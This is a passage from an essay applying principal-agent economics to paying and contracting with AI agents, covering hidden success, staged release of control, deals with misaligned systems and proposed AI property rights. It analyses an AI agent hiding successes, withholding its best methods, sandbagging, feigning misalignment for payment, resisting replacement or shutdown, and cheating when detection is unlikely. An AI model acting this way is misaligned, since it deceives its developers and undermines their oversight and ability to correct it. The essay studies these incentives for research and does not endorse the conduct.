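Li assumes that the agent can't hide a success, but the research agent might. Rising bonuses would then reward delay, because an agent that succeeded in the first period could collect 3.68 instead of 3.57 by waiting two periods. Li shows that when the agent can hide a success, the best bonuses stay level or fall over time under certain conditions. The result also depends on a finding being conclusive. Li has no general solution for findings that only make success more likely, but bonuses that ignore reports are close to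 the best possible when the finding is nearly conclusive.

In this model, the principal can commit to paying the bonuses it promises. The approach should still be useful to a firm that can't, because a firm that never asks for findings has less information to use against the agent. But it has to resist cutting the bonus after the agent succeeds.

### Releasing control in stages

An agent's productivity may change from day to day, in which case the firm learns less from today's performance about what it can demand later. Tian studies this case with a designer that commits at the start to the terms for every later date. One cost to the designer is the verification rent mentioned earlier.

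An ordinary menu must make both overstating and understating productivity unprofitable, and together these requirements fix how quickly rent rises with productivity. If the agent can only understate, its rent must rise at least that quickly but may rise faster. The verification rent is the excess. Tian defines it for a continuous range of types, but the earlier example in which the firm wanted 20 units from the stronger agent and 50 from the weaker one illustrates it. To get those outputs, the firm had to give the stronger agent a rent of 12.5. If the weaker agent could have posed as the stronger one, any rent above 2 for the stronger agent would have attracted it. The test made the larger rent possible by preventing the weaker agent from claiming it.

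Tian also gives a reason to release control in stages, where control might mean autonomy, access to tools or compute. To reduce rents, the designer gives most types less control than would be efficient. In one version of the model, each period's type is a fixed fraction of the previous one plus a random change, and the shortfall in control is multiplied by that same fraction every period. With a fraction of 0.8, about a third of the original shortfall remains after five periods. The designer can loosen its limits because what the agent knew at the start matters less over time.

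The argument is weaker for an AI model whose weights stay the same. Its productivity on a given kind of task probably changes little until the next version, so the fraction is close to 1 and the distortion hardly fades. The agent's hidden actions can also require separate limits, and Tian finds that the total distortion need not fall steadily. A developer may still have good reasons to start with tight limits, such as learning from mistakes while they do little harm, but those reasons don't depend on rents. And if the developer can't commit to loosening the limits on schedule, the agent has to consider what good early performance will lead the developer to demand.

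### Why an AI agent might doubt a promise

Repeated dealing can give a firm reason to keep its promises without a court. Suppose an agent makes 50 units a day and the firm promises to give it half of them after delivery. Once the firm has the units, it can hand over 25 or keep all 50. If the agent would never work again after a broken promise, the firm does at least as well by keeping its promise as long as the chance of another day's work is always at least one half.

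This threat works only if the agent remembers the broken promise. The firm can clear the research agent's memory every evening, or start a new copy with no record of it. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, by Lukas Finnveden, points out that people control much of what an AI system remembers and perceives, and that researchers already test AI systems on many kinds of made-up scenarios. A system offered payment could reasonably suspect another test.

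If the agent doubts it will be paid, the firm keeps less, even if it means to pay. If the agent thinks the chance of payment is q, a promised share of one half gets the firm 50q units, of which it keeps 25q. When q is one half, the firm keeps 12.5 units, compared with 25 if the agent were sure of payment. Promising a larger share doesn't help, because one half is still the best share for a firm that pays.

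Developers can also change what a model believes. Invented documents convinced Kimi K2.6 that a test and its penalty were real, and a developer could use the same method to make a false promise look real. A model that knows about the method has reason to distrust everything it seems to remember about its developer's good faith.

Training also creates a more severe version of the ratchet effect. If the agent shows once how to finish ten analyses a day, the developer can train a successor on its work. The successor may then do the same work without pay, in which case the agent loses all its future rent. This is also an objection to paying AI systems at all, since a developer that can train an agent to work willingly doesn't need to pay it. But the developer can only train on work that it has seen and can judge. If the agent hides its best methods, its successor can't imitate them, so the developer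 might have to pay for the first demonstration even if it pays for nothing afterwards.

### Deals, honesty policies and compensation

AI safety researchers have proposed making deals with misaligned systems that are too weak to take over but capable enough to help control later ones. Such a system has poor alternatives, because its developer will soon replace it and a more powerful successor with different goals may have no reason to reward it. The developer would offer to reward the system for admitting that it is misaligned, working honestly on safety research, or monitoring other systems.

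The payment would go to a foundation whose trustees represent the system's interests, so the system would have to trust the trustees more than the developer. The trustees would release some of the money once they could partly confirm that the system had kept its side of the deal, and hold most of it until better tools could check the records for sabotage or withheld ideas. The delay would make the deal worth little to a system that cares only about the near future.

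One objection is that payment could make a dangerous system more powerful. The proposal lets the trustees refuse harmful spending, but every restriction makes the money worth less to the system. If the trustees would block half of what the system wants to buy, a dollar in the fund may be worth only 50 cents to it. The deal works best with a system whose goals are strange but harmless, while the systems that most worry developers may want what the trustees would refuse.

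A system could also collect the payment by pretending to be misaligned. The developer can guard against this by paying only if later evidence shows that the system was misaligned and able to help. But then a system that honestly confesses may get nothing because its evidence was weak, and the developer has an excuse not to pay. The developer should at least state in the offer what checks the system's claim has to pass. Negotiating is also riskier for the system than for the developer, because the developer keeps whatever it learns, while the system may forget that the conversation took place.

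All such deals depend on the system believing the offer, and Redwood Research suggests three policies to make that more likely. The simplest is never to deceive AI systems about deals. Developers would list the situations in which they might need to be believed, such as offering to reward a system for revealing its goals or for no longer sandbagging, and never run fake versions of them. This policy would rule out one past experiment, in which researchers offered a model a deal to confess a hidden goal and had no way to follow through when it did. Redwood Research acknowledges that the boundary is vague, because realistic tests contain many offers that benefit both sides.

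Under another policy, the developer chooses a string of text and promises that everything it tells a model alongside that string will be true. It filters the string out of ordinary users' messages so they can't use it to lie. A cryptographic signature would be an alternative, but Redwood Research knows of no scheme that a language model could check without outside tools, which the developer could tamper with. A model can recognize a string more easily than it can recognize the situations on a list. However, the string protects the model only if the developer controls its own staff, and the model can't confirm that from inside a conversation.

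The remaining policy is to compensate AI systems afterwards for helping at their own expense, especially if someone deceived them. Suppose the firm tricks the research agent into making 50 units for nothing. The agent has lost 12.5 and the firm has gained 50, so the firm would owe at least 12.5 and at most 50. If the agent trusts the policy, it can act as if the offer were honest. Because of the cap, a system that gave up an 80% chance of taking over the world could not expect anything close to 80% of the world's resources in return.

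Compensating a system for what it gave up also rewards bad character, because a system that would gladly have harmed people gives up more by cooperating than one that never wanted to. This gives systems a reason to seem more ruthless than they are. A firm could avoid the problem by basing compensation on the value of the help instead, but it would then sometimes pay too little to persuade a ruthless system to cooperate.

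The policies interfere with safety testing, because developers want to test models on every plausible input, including convincing lies about deals. Redwood Research proposes warning a model beforehand if it will face such lies. A model can then either undergo that kind of testing or trust what its developer tells it about deals, but not both. Redwood Research guesses that developers will rarely need both from the same model. That may be optimistic, because the most capable model is likely to be the one that most needs testing and whose help is most valuable.

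Redwood Research also recommends making these commitments public. Breaking a public promise is embarrassing, and years of public discussion would end up in later models' training data and be harder to fake than a single message. That data would also include the promises that developers changed, such as Anthropic's original promise to pause if safeguards weren't ready. A model that read it might conclude that its developer takes promises seriously but revises them when circumstances change, and such revisions cause the ratchet effect.

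Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models, and of those it uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It has also promised to interview models before retiring them and to keep a report with their weights. Claude Opus 3, retired on January 5, 2026, was the first to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

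Preserving a model's weights makes it possible to pay the model later, because a developer can't compensate or even consult a model it has deleted. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, objects that the promise to preserve weights ends if the company does, which ties the models' fortunes to Anthropic's. He suggests arranging for someone else to take over the weights in that case. To an economist, the tie has an advantage, because it gives a model that wants to be preserved a stake in the company's survival. But it gives the research agent no assurance that its terms won't get worse once it shows what it can do.

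### Contract and property rights

A firm's promise would be more credible if the agent could sue to enforce it. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes letting advanced AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue for injuries, as corporations can. Under current law, AI systems are property, and a contract between a person and an AI system is at best unenforceable.

The argument starts from a prisoner's dilemma. A company whose AI system shares 40% of the company's goals would rather replace it with one that shares 80%. The system expects this and has a reason to resist, which gives people a reason to act first. Both sides would be better off at peace, but neither can trust the other to keep the peace. Threatening the system with punishment adds little, because it already expects the company to shut it down. A promise never to shut it down isn't credible, because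 people could withdraw the promise as systems became more capable.

Salib and Goldstein don't think a contract could settle the conflict directly, because if one side broke an agreement not to destroy the other, nobody would be left to sue. They rely instead on many small trades, such as computing power for a cancer drug. Each trade makes both sides a little richer, and the prospect of more gives each a reason to keep the other around. For this to work, people must have something worth buying. Salib and Goldstein expect that they will, even if AI systems become better at everything, because a system with extremely valuable uses for its time would still gain by leaving other work to people. But that doesn't guarantee people a good price for their work, or prevent a powerful system from taking what it wants.

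A right to make contracts is also worth less to an agent whose preferences the other party can edit. If the owner can retrain the research agent to accept any terms, the agent's agreement is little evidence that the terms are good for it. An AI system would probably need some protection from retraining before its contracts meant much, but such protection would conflict with one of the main ways developers correct a misaligned system.

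The two authors also make an economic argument in Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*. Unfree workers have little reason to work hard or invent anything, because someone else takes what they produce. In the running model, this corresponds to a share of zero, at which the agent produces nothing. The essay cites a study by Markevich and Zhuravskaya, which found that abolishing Russian serfdom raised industrial output by 39% to 86% and GDP by nearly 18%. It also cites the economist János Kornai's finding that energy workers in East Germany were less than half as productive as those in West Germany. On Soviet farms, the roughly 3% of land still in private hands reportedly produced around half of the nation's food.

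These figures support the general point about incentives, but they don't separate effort from other causes. East and West Germany also differed in equipment and management. We can infer little about effort from private plots' share of the land if farmers spent much more time on each acre or grew different food there. The figures for serfdom are the most relevant, though abolition also let people move to better jobs.

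The comparison with serfs may not carry over to AI, because a developer might train a system to work hard for nothing, whereas no lord could change what serfs wanted. Salib and Goldstein reply that nobody knows how to do this reliably, so advanced systems will have some goals of their own and will shirk when that serves them. Their conclusion depends on this assumption, which they include in their definition of advanced AI. If more resources wouldn't help a system pursue the goals it doesn't share with its developer, offering it more resources will not make it work harder.

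They also argue that coercion is a poor substitute for pay, partly because monitoring and punishing AI systems would be harder and more expensive than doing the same to people. This is debatable, because a developer can record everything the research agent writes and run the same task on a hundred copies, which no overseer could do with a human worker. But a record of the agent's work doesn't show what it could have done, and all the copies may hold back in the same way.

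Even if rights raise output, people have to share it with AI systems. The essay considers an economy in which AI systems end up consuming half of all resources. People are then better off only once the economy is more than twice as large as it would have been without the rights. This would take about 72 years if rights raised annual growth from 3% to 4%, and about 36 years if they raised it to 5%. Until then, people would have less than without the rights, though taxes on AI systems could shorten the wait. Salib and Goldstein would also let AI companies take a share of their systems' earnings, so that the companies still had a reason to build them. That share weakens the agent's incentive to produce. If the firm pays 0.5 per unit and the provider takes 40% of it, the research agent gets 0.3 and makes 30 units instead of 50.

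The firm can't fine an agent that owns nothing, and letting the agent own property would help with this problem. In the earlier example with a rent of 5.6, savings of 30 that a court could take would cut the required audit rate from 98% to 45%. *Consider granting AIs freedom*, an essay in favor of such rights, similarly argues that a system with roughly human-level ability that wants only to make paperclips would do better by buying them openly than by stealing, because getting caught would end its production.

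A critic replying to the essay argues that the system would still cheat whenever it stood to gain. A system that can own property can make more paperclips, and one that can also break the law unnoticed can make more still. In the critic's example, a crime has a 40% chance of detection and would double the system's wealth if undetected. Even if the system lost everything when caught, its expected wealth would be 1.2 times what it has now, so a system that cares only about expected wealth would commit the crime. The author replies that most people with conflicting aims still cooperate under well-designed laws. The critic thinks this depends heavily on a human wish to fit in, which AI systems may not share.

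Both arguments can be right. Savings deter small thefts that the firm is likely to catch, but do little to deter large ones that it is unlikely to catch. Savings also change what the agent can do instead of working for the firm. If the research agent could use its savings to buy compute and work for itself, the firm might have to offer it a larger share to keep it.
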